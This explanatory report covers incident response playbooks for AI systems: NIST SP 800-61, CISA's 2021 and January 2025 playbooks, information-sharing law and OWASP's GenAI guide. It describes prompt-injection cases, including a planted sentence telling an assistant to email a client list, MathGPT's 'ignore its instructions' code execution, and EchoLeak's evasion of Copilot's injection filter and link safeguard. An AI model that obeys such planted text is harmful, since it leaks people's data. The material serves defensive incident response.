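# AI incident response playbooks from government agencies and industry coalitions

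## How incident response playbooks work, and where AI systems strain them

When an intruder breaks into an organisation's computers, steals its data or takes its services offline, the organisation has to find out what happened, stop it, repair the damage and learn from it. This work is called incident response, and a playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in what order, for a given kind of incident. Since January 2025, several government agencies and industry coalitions have published playbooks and similar guides for incidents in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the software-security foundation OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI. These guides take much of their structure from ordinary cybersecurity, where responders had refined it for decades on servers, laptops and networks.

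### Policy, plan, framework, playbook

The usual reference for that older practice is Special Publication (SP) 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces it to a 1991 NIST publication. NIST released the first SP 800-61 in 2004, Revision 2 in August 2012 and Revision 3 in April 2025, and is now considering changes for AI.

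Revision 2 of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) separates three kinds of document. In a policy, management commits itself to incident response, defines what counts as an incident and assigns authority, including whether the response team may disconnect or confiscate equipment. The plan is a roadmap for building the response capability. It covers goals, resources and measures of success, and needs senior approval and a review at least once a year. Procedures contain the technical steps, checklists and forms that responders use during an incident. Cichonski and colleagues say organisations should test procedures for accuracy and usefulness before distributing them, and expect standardised responses to reduce mistakes made under stress.

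*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a playbook as a format that makes procedures easier to use by giving people concrete tasks to perform in a particular scenario. Because nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, it advises organisations to cover the most common incidents and a few operations that may become urgent, such as rebuilding the system through which everyone logs in.

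A framework is more general, listing results that an organisation should reach and leaving the steps to the organisation. When a password is stolen, for example, the policy allows the duty officer to unplug the server, and the plan establishes the role of duty officer. The framework lists containment among the things a competent organisation achieves. The playbook gives the duty officer's steps, which are to disable the account, copy the memory and disk, and telephone the server's owner. The titles of the AI documents include "playbook", "guide", "framework" and "practices", but they do not reliably show whether a document contains a policy, plan, framework or playbook.

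### Four phases, six steps, six functions

Cichonski and colleagues divide the incident response lifecycle into four phases. Preparation covers everything an organisation does beforehand. In detection and analysis, responders work out whether an incident has occurred and how far it reaches. The third phase combines containment (stopping the spread), eradication (removing the cause) and recovery (returning the system to service). Post-incident activity produces a report on the incident's cause, its cost and how to prevent similar ones. In practice, teams move back and forth between phases. For example, a team removing malware from one machine often finds it on another and returns to analysis.

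Many practitioners learn a six-step version from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. SANS's *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack* (2017) lists the steps as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. This version differs only slightly from NIST's, splitting its third phase into three. Mitropoulos writes in *Review 6 phases of incident response for GCIH exam prep* that the split can help an organisation state explicitly what each stage requires.

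Revision 3 made a larger change, replacing the phases with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security outcomes. Nelson and colleagues argue that the circular lifecycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to draw lessons learns them too late. Govern sets strategy and policy; Identify builds an understanding of current risks; Protect puts safeguards in place; Detect finds and analyses possible attacks; Respond acts on an incident; Recover restores what it damaged. Only the last three make up incident response. Lessons from every function can feed at any time into Improvement, a category within Identify.

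| Revision 2 (2012) | Six-step version | Revision 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Identification | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment; eradication; recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Identify (Improvement) |

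The revision leaves out the kind of practical advice that fills the 2012 guide, such as what to pack in the bag that a responder takes to the scene. Nelson and colleagues judged that such detail now changes too fast, and differs too much between technologies, for one static document to hold. Their revision consists mostly of tables that rate each outcome as high, medium or low in importance for incident response. An organisation that wants to know what to do during an incident has to look elsewhere, which partly explains why playbooks from other bodies matter more than they did. The revision refers readers to CISA for examples. It also lets each organisation keep whichever lifecycle suits it, and the four phases are still in everyday use although they have been officially replaced.

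### A government playbook, and a stolen password

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) are the main example of government playbooks. A May 2021 executive order directed CISA to write standard procedures for US federal civilian agencies. One playbook covers vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and requires agencies to classify every system as not affected, susceptible or compromised. The other covers incidents, following NIST's lifecycle and adding binding duties. An agency must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred, and CISA responds within an hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. At the end, the agency submits a completed checklist and a report, and CISA decides whether to close the case or require more work.

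Suppose an attacker obtains the password of a service account, which is used by software rather than a person, and logs in with it to an agency's file server one night. The rest of this example draws on steps from both CISA and Cichonski and colleagues.

Preparation determines whether anyone notices an intrusion. The agency needs to collect telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, in one place. It also needs a baseline of normal activity, so that a login at an odd hour stands out. It needs clean installation images for rebuilding the server, contact lists, and a way for responders to talk outside the network the intruder may be watching.

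An alert about a login from an unfamiliar address starts the detection and analysis phase. The analyst first checks for an innocent explanation, such as an administrator doing maintenance from home. If the analyst finds none, the agency declares an incident to CISA. Responders copy the server's memory and disk before anyone disturbs them, and combine records from the firewall, server and login system into a timeline. They use a standard set of questions to determine how the intruder got in, with what level of privilege, and whether the intruder has moved to other machines, left a way back in, or copied data out. Cichonski and colleagues advise working in pairs, so that one person can record each step while the other does the technical work.

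To contain the intrusion, the team isolates the server, changes the stolen password and any others under suspicion, and blocks the address. The hard part is timing. An intruder who holds three accounts and loses one learns that the defenders have noticed, and may switch to methods they cannot see. But while the team maps the full extent of the intrusion, the intruder can still act. CISA asks defenders to weigh these two risks and suggests small precautions to avoid alerting the attacker, such as warning users of compromised machines by telephone instead of email.

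Eradication means rebuilding the server from a trusted image, resetting the passwords and patching the vulnerability that let the attacker in. In recovery, the team reconnects the server, tests it and monitors it closely. If the intruder reappears, the team returns to containment and analysis. Afterwards, the people involved hold a review, which CISA calls a hotwash, to look for the root cause and for gaps in policies, tools and training. They also add new alerts for the attacker's methods.

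This response works because the file server behaves consistently enough for the team to recognise abnormal behaviour, the cause is something they can find and replace (in this case a password), and there is an intruder to shut out.

### Terms for AI systems and attacks on them

Most of the AI systems in the newer guides are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a document store for documents related to a question and passes them to the model, which uses them to answer. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools and acting in other systems, for example by searching files, sending email or running code.

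Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in, and indirect when it sits in material the model reads, such as a web page or a document in a RAG store. Data poisoning is an attempt to change a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it trains on or retrieves. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy or recover some of its parameters, without breaking into the machine it runs on.

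### The same server, with an assistant on it

Now suppose the agency has an AI assistant that uses the service account on the file server, answers staff questions from the documents there, and can send email. One night it emails a list of the agency's clients to an outside address. The records show a valid account, logged in with the correct password, reading a file and sending an email, both of which it has permission to do.

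The assistant first differs from the server when a responder repeats the request to see what happens. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can lead to different answers, and small differences in the retrieved documents can matter as much. If the leak occurs in one run out of a hundred, a responder who repeats the request twenty times will see nothing wrong about 82 per cent of the time. It takes about 300 runs to reduce the chance of missing the leak to one in twenty, even assuming that every run reproduces the conditions of the original night. For the same reason, a few successful tests after a repair establish very little during recovery. Integrity checks do not help much either. Cichonski and colleagues recommend taking a checksum, a short digital fingerprint, of each important file to detect later changes, but the checksums of the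 model's files can be identical before, during and after the leak.

Employees do not behave identically every day either, and Cichonski and colleagues warned in 2012 that comparing activity against a profile seldom detects incidents accurately. Security teams cope with unpredictable people by recording what they did, and they can do the same for AI assistants by keeping the request, the documents the system fetched, the model version, its settings and every action it took. Many organisations, however, have no such records. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a May 2026 workshop, James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, and Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues that an investigation fails unless the organisation has already captured what it needs to reproduce the event. Both firms have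 a commercial interest in solving this problem, but their point holds regardless, because a prompt that nobody stored cannot be recovered later.

Suppose the records do exist, and they show that the assistant had read a document that an outside contractor uploaded a week earlier. Halfway down, a sentence in ordinary English instructs any AI system that reads it to send the client list to a certain address. A virus scanner has no malicious program to match, and a new document in a shared folder is routine. The eradication steps from the stolen-password case would not help. If responders rebuild the server from a clean image, reset the password, and restore the documents from last night's backup, the assistant will read the same sentence again. Responders have to find the document and every copy of it, including those in the assistant's search index. No patch will stop the model from following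 the next such sentence, so the lasting repair is likely to be a limit on what the assistant may send and to whom.

Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because the harmful behaviour sits in the model's parameters, millions or billions of numbers that no one can read line by line. The team must go back to an earlier version or, if it can identify the bad data, train again without it. An agency that rents the model from a supplier cannot copy the relevant machine as evidence and depends on what the supplier agrees to do. Robert Saul, who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, notes in the NIST programme that recovery calls for machine-learning engineers and data scientists who may never have taken part in an incident response. Containment is also more complicated than it was for the file server, where isolating the machine achieved most of it in one step.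 Saul points to awkward choices here, since responders may have to stop an agent halfway through a task, return to an older model or cut off a document store on which other systems depend.

An AI assistant can also leak client data when no one means any harm. If a staff member asks it to send a client list "to Anna in accounts" and it picks an Anna at another company from the address book, the clients still lose their privacy. Whether this is a security incident depends on the definition. Nelson and colleagues use one from US law, under which an incident endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or violates security policies or rules on acceptable use. The misdirected email probably qualifies, at least if the agency's rules forbid sending client data outside. But every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give begins with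 an attacker. Cichonski and colleagues were a little broader and included a user who exposes sensitive files through a file-sharing service. Other AI failures fit neither definition easily. An assistant that gives a member of the public dangerous medical advice may harm that person without affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any information.

CISA's 2021 playbook is narrower still. It covers confirmed malicious activity that could amount to a major incident and excludes, among other cases, incidents that responders believe to result "from unintentional behavior only". That exclusion was sensible for lost laptops and misdirected files. It is harder to apply to the assistant, because the first night's records show the same account, email and list of clients whether the cause was a hidden sentence or a plain mistake. To find out which it was, responders must preserve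 the evidence, build the timeline and trace the cause, which is the work the playbook exists to organise. If the cause was a mistake, most of CISA's standard questions, about how the adversary got in, moved around and kept access, have no answer. The list also lacks the useful questions, about the assistant's permissions and the wording of the request.

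## CISA's playbook of January 2025: sharing information about attacks on AI systems

CISA's 2021 playbook had no questions for responders about an AI assistant's permissions or the request that set it off. The agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), published on 14 January 2025, includes some of these questions. It came out of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership that CISA set up in 2021 so that government agencies and companies could plan cyber defence together. In this playbook, responders answer the questions to tell CISA and other organisations about an attack on an AI system, so that those organisations can look for the same attack on their own systems.

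### Two exercises and a draft

CISA developed the playbook using two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June 2024. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco that September. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners took part and helped shape the playbook.

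Through tabletop exercises, CISA hoped to learn what information people need to share about an AI incident beyond what they would share about an ordinary intrusion. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, including examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and finding weaknesses in the response plans of both industry and government. In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The draft was titled *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook*, and CISA dropped the word "incident" before publication.

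In CISA's announcement, the playbook was praised by Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, which sell security products, and by Stability AI, which develops image-generating models. Their statements show that companies with information to share were willing to support the project publicly, but they are not independent assessments, because the companies had helped to write the playbook or were partners in JCDC. The announcement contains no findings from the exercises, such as what participants found difficult or which parts of the draft CISA changed as a result.

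### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

CISA's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident adapts the general one in US law. It covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of these.

Because the definition includes imminent danger, a company can report an attack that it stopped before any damage occurred. Among attacks on models, model extraction breaches confidentiality, data poisoning damages integrity, and a flood of computationally demanding queries that makes a chatbot unusable threatens availability. The definition also covers other systems that the AI system works on or produces, such as a file server that an assistant can search or a program that a coding model has written.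 Stored information includes the documents in a RAG store and records of users' conversations.

The phrase "without lawful authority" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A tester who attacks a chatbot with its owner's permission does not cause an incident. The hidden sentence that made the assistant email its client list fits the definition if "authority" means the attacker's authority rather than the account's permissions. The email to the wrong Anna involved no attacker, so careful readers could disagree about whether the definition covers it.

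The definition also covers incidents in which the AI itself plays no special part. One of the playbook's cases is Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police forces. In 2020 a security researcher found that Clearview had misconfigured a server holding its source code, so that anyone could register an account and read the code. The code contained credentials for cloud storage, where the researcher found about 70,000 videos. Nobody had manipulated a model, and any organization with a server could have made the same mistake. The case belongs in the playbook because the exposed code and data were part of an AI system.

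CISA's playbook excludes AI safety, by which it means risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells organisations to handle those under their own procedures. It also excludes fairness and ethics. The playbook therefore doesn't cover a hospital chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice because it was badly trained, or a hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants. If an attacker had poisoned the chatbot's training data, the same advice would be evidence of a security incident. The hospital could then use the playbook to report the poisoning, but it would have to look elsewhere for instructions on warning its patients. Responders may not know at first whether an attack caused the dangerous advice.

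### What the playbook leaves to the responder

CISA's AI playbook explains what responders should report, to whom and with what restrictions, and what CISA may do with the report. It contains no procedures for containment, eradication or recovery, so it does not cover, for example, whether to switch off an agent halfway through a task or how to find every copy of a poisoned document.

CISA asks JCDC partners to integrate the playbook into their existing response processes, and says that it imposes no requirements and overrides no legal duties. In the incident response lifecycle described by Cichonski and colleagues, a team would use the playbook during detection and analysis, when it has facts that others could use, and again after the incident, when it can explain the cause. CISA encourages partners to share "early and often", since AI systems are complex and the root cause of a problem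 can be hard to find. A company that waits until it understands everything may leave others exposed to the same attack for weeks.

Partners are also supposed to share information when there has been no incident. This routine sharing covers malicious activity, trends, assessments and reports they have yet to publish. Anyone outside JCDC may send information to the same email address.

### Deciding who may see a report

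Before a company shares information, it has to decide how widely recipients may pass it on. The first of the playbook's two checklists covers these restrictions, and the main tool is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels used by security teams worldwide. Under TLP:RED, only the individual recipients may see the information. TLP:AMBER lets them share it with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits it to their own organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community but not publication. TLP:CLEAR, the label on CISA's own fact sheet about the playbook, sets no limit.

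The right label can change as an incident develops. Suppose a company discovers a way to make its chatbot reveal customers' records. It might send the details to CISA under TLP:RED while it repairs the flaw, since anyone else who had them could repeat the attack. After the repair, the company could relabel the report TLP:GREEN or TLP:CLEAR so that others could check their own chatbots. The labels work only if recipients honour them. If a label is so strict that only CISA's own analysts may see the information, CISA can warn few potential victims with it.

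### The nine headings

The second checklist, which CISA arranges under nine headings, is the core of the playbook. Most of its items would suit a report about any intrusion.

| Heading | Ordinary contents | Contents specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident, attempt, scan or vulnerability; source of the information; confidence in it | None |
| First detection | How the attacker got in; addresses, domains and file fingerprints; times | None |
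| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws under attack or of critical concern; public demonstrations of an exploit | None |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | Supporting software, libraries and hardware | Model name, version, task, architecture, source and lifecycle phase; training dataset; developer; agent or copilot platforms |
| Affected users or victims | Number, sector and location; information lost; type and severity of harm | External systems that the model could reach directly |
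| Broader impacts | Spread to other machines; effects on business, suppliers and critical infrastructure | Origin of data |
| Mitigations | Status and type of repair | Rollback or update of a model |
| Attribution | Attacker's identity, tools and techniques | Type of attack on the AI; technique from MITRE ATLAS |
| Technical data and analysis | Links to earlier malware and attacks; traces on the machine | The adversarial prompt together with the model's response |

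MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, with case studies. It lets companies describe similar attacks in the same terms, as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue does for ordinary intrusions.

Among the AI-specific fields, the model's version lets other users check whether they run the same one, and information about its training data may reveal a shared source of poisoning. The list of systems the model could reach helps a responder estimate the possible damage, because an agent with access to email and a customer database is much more dangerous to its owner than a chatbot that can only produce text. The prompt and response together let another company try the attack itself.

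The checklist has no separate fields for some details that would help a recipient test its own system. CISA does not ask how many times the sender tried the prompt or how often it worked, so a recipient whose own few attempts fail cannot tell whether its system is safe. The checklist also has no explicit place for the documents that a RAG system had retrieved when it misbehaved. A sender could include all this under technical data, and CISA welcomes incomplete reports and information beyond the checklist, but a hurried responder is more likely to supply the items listed.

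### Reporting the MathGPT attack

MathGPT, one of the playbook's examples, was a public website that answered mathematical questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to turn each question into a short Python program, then ran the program and displayed the result. This design made sense because language models of that period were poor at arithmetic, but it also let anyone who could influence what the model wrote run code on the website's server.

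In January 2023 a researcher tried this by entering text that told the model to ignore its instructions and write a program of his choosing. One program displayed the server's environment variables (settings available to the software running on it), including the secret key that the website used to pay for its access to GPT-3. Another never finished, and the website stopped responding. The researcher told the operators of MathGPT and of Streamlit, the service that hosted it, and they replaced the key and blocked some kinds of prompt.

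Suppose the operators had reported this to JCDC the same day, using the second checklist. They would record a confirmed vulnerability under the description, and note that they had learned about it directly from the person who found it. They would give the question box as the point of entry under first detection, along with the times of the attempts. The usual technical clues would be of little use to others, because the researcher's internet address is not worth blocking and there is no malicious file with a fingerprint that a scanner could look for.

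The most useful part of the report would begin with the affected AI artifacts. The operators would name GPT-3 and OpenAI, say that the model turned questions into code, and explain that the website ran this code automatically. They would list the systems the model could reach, including the server and, through the stolen key, the website's paid account with OpenAI. Under broader impacts, they would note that an attacker could have used up the account's budget or kept the site offline. Under attribution, they would say that a researcher found the flaw through direct prompt injection and cite the matching entry in MITRE ATLAS. The technical data would contain the prompts and their output.

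The entry under the mitigations heading should be candid about how well each measure worked. Replacing the key made the stolen copy useless, but blocking some prompts was a weaker measure because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in countless other ways. Readers who run similar websites would learn more from the basic cause. MathGPT ran code written by a model on a machine that also held secrets. The remedy is to run such code in an isolated environment with no secrets and a strict time limit, whichever model writes it.

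### From report to defensive action

JCDC partners can report by email or through a web form, which CISA recommends because it is encrypted. Partners who use the form should also email a JCDC representative. Vulnerabilities that are not yet public should go through CISA's separate process for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the software's maker agree on when to publish the details.

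CISA first combines the report with others on the same subject and checks whether it is accurate. Analysts then examine it, remove details that would identify the sender and add information from other sources. Three similar chatbot reports in a week, from a bank, a retailer and a water company, would suggest a campaign rather than an isolated incident. Depending on the TLP label, CISA may then share what it has learned with companies, other federal bodies, state and local governments, and partners abroad, and may also publish it.

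In more serious cases, CISA moves to what it calls enhanced coordination, in which several organisations work on the problem at once. CISA may take one or more actions, including warning victims, sharing ways to detect the attack, disrupting the attacker's infrastructure and offering direct help. The 2025 playbook sets no deadlines for these actions, whereas the 2021 playbook requires CISA to answer a federal agency's report within an hour.

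The playbook's PyTorch case shows why coordination can be necessary. PyTorch is a widely used free library for building machine-learning models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, with the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed. For about five days, people who installed the test version on Linux received the attacker's package instead of the real one. The malicious package collected files from their machines, including keys for logging in to other computers, and sent them to the attacker.

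No single organisation had all the information or could fix the whole problem. PyTorch's developers renamed the component, and PyPI's operators could remove the malicious package, but neither had a list of the people who had installed it and needed to know that their login keys might have been stolen. An organisation that monitored its own network could search its records for traffic to the attacker's address, but only if somebody told it the address. CISA is well placed to do this because it can send the address to many organisations at once, contact those that report a match, and ask law enforcement and internet companies to act against the address. Without such a body, each victim has to find the developers' announcement and realise that it applies to them.

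These clues are easy to share because they are exact, so a computer can search millions of records for one address or package name. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears* (2025) describes an automated government programme that exchanges such indicators directly between machines. A prompt injection is much harder to share this way, because the next attacker can reuse the idea but change every word. The PyTorch attack is therefore an easier test of the playbook than MathGPT. Its victims were AI developers, but the attack was ordinary software tampering, and defenders already knew how to exchange warnings about that.

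### Legal protection for companies that share

When a company describes its own security failure to the government, a customer might sue, a regulator might use the report against it, a journalist might obtain the report under freedom of information law, and a competitor might learn a trade secret. CISA relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers often call CISA 2015, to reduce these risks. A different law, passed in 2018, created the agency, which keeps its core powers even when the 2015 Act lapses, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

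The Act lets companies share certain information with the government despite other laws that might forbid it. According to CISA, the information remains exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, regulators may not use it for enforcement, and sharing it does not waive a company's legal privilege or its rights in proprietary information. Companies are also protected from liability for what they share through a process that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has to run. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, also lists an exemption from antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information.

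These protections apply to the AI-related information a company sends only if it is a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, as the Act defines them. An indicator is, broadly, information necessary to describe a threat, such as a method of getting past a security control or the harm that an incident caused. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

The MathGPT report shows how this could divide a single document. The prompts look like indicators because they describe a method of exploiting a vulnerability. The account of what the researcher obtained also looks like an indicator, while the rule about running model-written code in isolation looks like a defensive measure. Details of a model's architecture and training data are harder to classify. They might be necessary to describe the threat if an attacker had poisoned the data, but they would explain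 very little about the MathGPT case. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving them out, even though the second checklist has a field for them.

The Act also does not treat an action as a cybersecurity threat if it only violates a consumer service's terms. A user who tricks a chatbot into writing something its developer prohibits may have done only that. The case for protection is much stronger if the user tricks it into revealing another person's records. Companies must make reasonable efforts to remove personal information not needed to describe the threat, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. This can be laborious with a chatbot because users type all sorts of private details into the conversations that a responder would want to share.

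Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. Experts told the auditors that uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. The auditors also noted that the information-sharing law predates generative AI, which makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI. A company unsure whether its report qualifies under the law can avoid the legal risk by not sharing it.

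### A law with an expiry date

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, less than nine months after CISA published the playbook. Congress missed that deadline during a government shutdown. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025) reports that the law ending the shutdown restored the Act on 12 November 2025, until 30 January 2026. Congress missed the new deadline by a few days and renewed the Act on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that lawmakers extended the Act again in September 2026, in a temporary funding bill.

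In early December 2026 the Act was therefore in force, but only until 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence. That definition would not by itself settle whether a description of a model's training data counts as a threat indicator.

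The Senate had yet to agree. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had refused to support a long renewal unless it also stopped federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that the defence bill was in final negotiations and that leaders were considering combining it with a funding bill. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports talks about another temporary funding measure, lasting until late March. Congress had passed the Act's previous extensions as part of funding laws, so another short renewal was at least possible.

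Wiley Rein notes that the February 2026 renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date. A company that shared information during either lapse was therefore eventually protected, but it could not have known this when it decided whether to share. CISA's fact sheet of 14 January 2025 describes the protections without mentioning that they could expire, so a company that relied on it alone during a lapse would have misjudged its legal position.

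The practical effect of the lapses is less clear. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the first lapse had a limited effect on information sharing. Bureaucracy Times cites Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange information about attacks. He had also seen little change in sharing without a long-term extension. However, 35 business associations told Congress in November 2026 that the speed of sharing depended on the legal certainty the Act provides. They have an interest in keeping the law because it shields their members from lawsuits.

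The apparent lack of damage is only weak evidence that the Act is unnecessary. The lapses were short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew the law, as it did. Established partners also have contracts and habits that continue when the law lapses. A company deciding whether to make its first report about an attack on its AI model may have neither, and the reports that such companies decided not to send are hard to count.

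### Voluntary reports and a smaller agency

Even when the Act is in force, a company need not report anything to JCDC. It may fear embarrassment more than a lawsuit, or doubt that CISA will send anything useful in return. AI developers can also exchange information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Voluntary sharing has the advantage that companies can discuss an early suspicion without having to prove it or meet a legal threshold. But if the companies with the worst incidents are the most reluctant to report them, CISA will misjudge how often attacks on AI systems succeed.

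Congress has already required companies to report some serious incidents, in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the resulting rule would cover many companies in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology. They would have 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 to complete the rule. The White House began reviewing it on 1 October 2026, and it looked likely to take effect in early 2027.

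The AI playbook covers many incidents that the mandatory rule would not. The rule applies only to substantial incidents that involve actual danger, whereas the playbook also covers imminent danger. An operator in MathGPT's position, with a small website and a helpful researcher, would probably have nothing to report under the rule, but the information could still protect a larger company that had made the same mistake. In a serious attack on an AI system at a power company, both might apply. The company would need to meet the legal deadline first, then decide whether to also share the adversarial prompt and model details.

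Federal News Network describes a second government channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury Department set up to help companies and agencies find and repair vulnerabilities more quickly with advanced AI. Business associations told Congress that Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 Act's protections. The clearinghouse gives a company that has found a weakness in an AI system another place to get help, but the company must also decide where to report the weakness first.

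CISA's workforce fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, though these totals do not show how many people at JCDC still work on AI reports. The work that the playbook describes is labour-intensive, because somebody has to check each report, remove the sender's identity, compare the report with others and telephone the victims. If that takes too long, a company that shared early gets little benefit and has less reason to share the next time.

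Attacks on AI systems have also changed since the two exercises, and an old checklist may omit the information responders most need to share. Jen Easterly, CISA's director when the playbook appeared, promised in CISA's announcement that the agency would update it regularly. She left office six days later, when the administration changed. The fact sheet and its nine-heading checklist still have their original date, 14 January 2025.

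## OWASP's guide of July 2025: response procedures for security teams using generative AI

CISA's playbook left containment, eradication and recovery to each organisation's own procedures. Members of OWASP's GenAI Security Project looked for public guidance on those steps for AI systems and found little. They also realised that responding to incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would probably fall to people like them. This led to OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0*, which came out on 28 July 2025 and lists 22 contributors.

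The guide is for security practitioners who know how to handle an intrusion but may know little about language models. OWASP describes it as a complement to existing processes, so it focuses on the parts of a response that generative AI changes, and teams still need their ordinary procedures for the rest. After a long section on preparation, the guide follows the four-phase NIST lifecycle of Cichonski and colleagues, which NIST had replaced three months earlier.

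Version 1.0 still appears to be current. In November 2026, the latest entries in OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* list included new editions of several other guides but not of this one. The guide's vulnerability numbers, however, come from the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on large language models, in which LLM03 means supply chain and LLM06 means excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs). In the 2026 edition, LLM03 means excessive agency, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026). A responder who looks up one of the guide's numbers in the newer list may therefore prepare for the wrong problem.

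### A definition that does not require an attacker

OWASP defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". Its examples include a self-driving car crash caused by an AI fault, a leak of sensitive data, the spread of misinformation and discriminatory decisions. The AI must play a central role in the cause or the effect, but the event need not involve an attacker or a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This makes the definition much broader than CISA's.

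OWASP considers the definition of an AI incident from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) the most useful existing one. The OECD's expert group defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to specific harms. OWASP does not fully explain its preference, and the definition it adopts is broader because it includes "risk-elevating" outcomes, which can occur before anyone is harmed.

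OWASP also claims, too strongly, that no authoritative government body has defined an AI incident. CISA had published a working definition six months before the guide, in a playbook that OWASP lists among its references, and the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident". Neither definition is as broad as OWASP wanted, however, and CISA's covers only security. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still quoted OWASP's claim in a slide presentation in February 2026.

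Five cases illustrate the definition. One is MathGPT, a case CISA had also used. In another, Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a passenger false information about the airline's bereavement fares. The passenger missed out on a refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The chatbot had hallucinated, meaning it produced a plausible falsehood without anyone attacking it.

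Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it. Users bombarded it with extremist messages, and within hours it was posting hateful messages itself. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologised. By OWASP's account, nobody had broken into Microsoft's servers. Users had only sent messages, which Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from without filtering.

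EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can process a user's email. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. They worded the email as instructions to a human reader, which got it past the filter for prompt injection. The email also contained a link designed to pick up sensitive data in its web address when Copilot processed the message. The link's unusual formatting evaded a safeguard that removes suspicious links, and the researchers used quirks in two other Microsoft products to get around a further restriction. The vulnerability scored 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. Microsoft patched it, and OWASP reports that no customers were affected.

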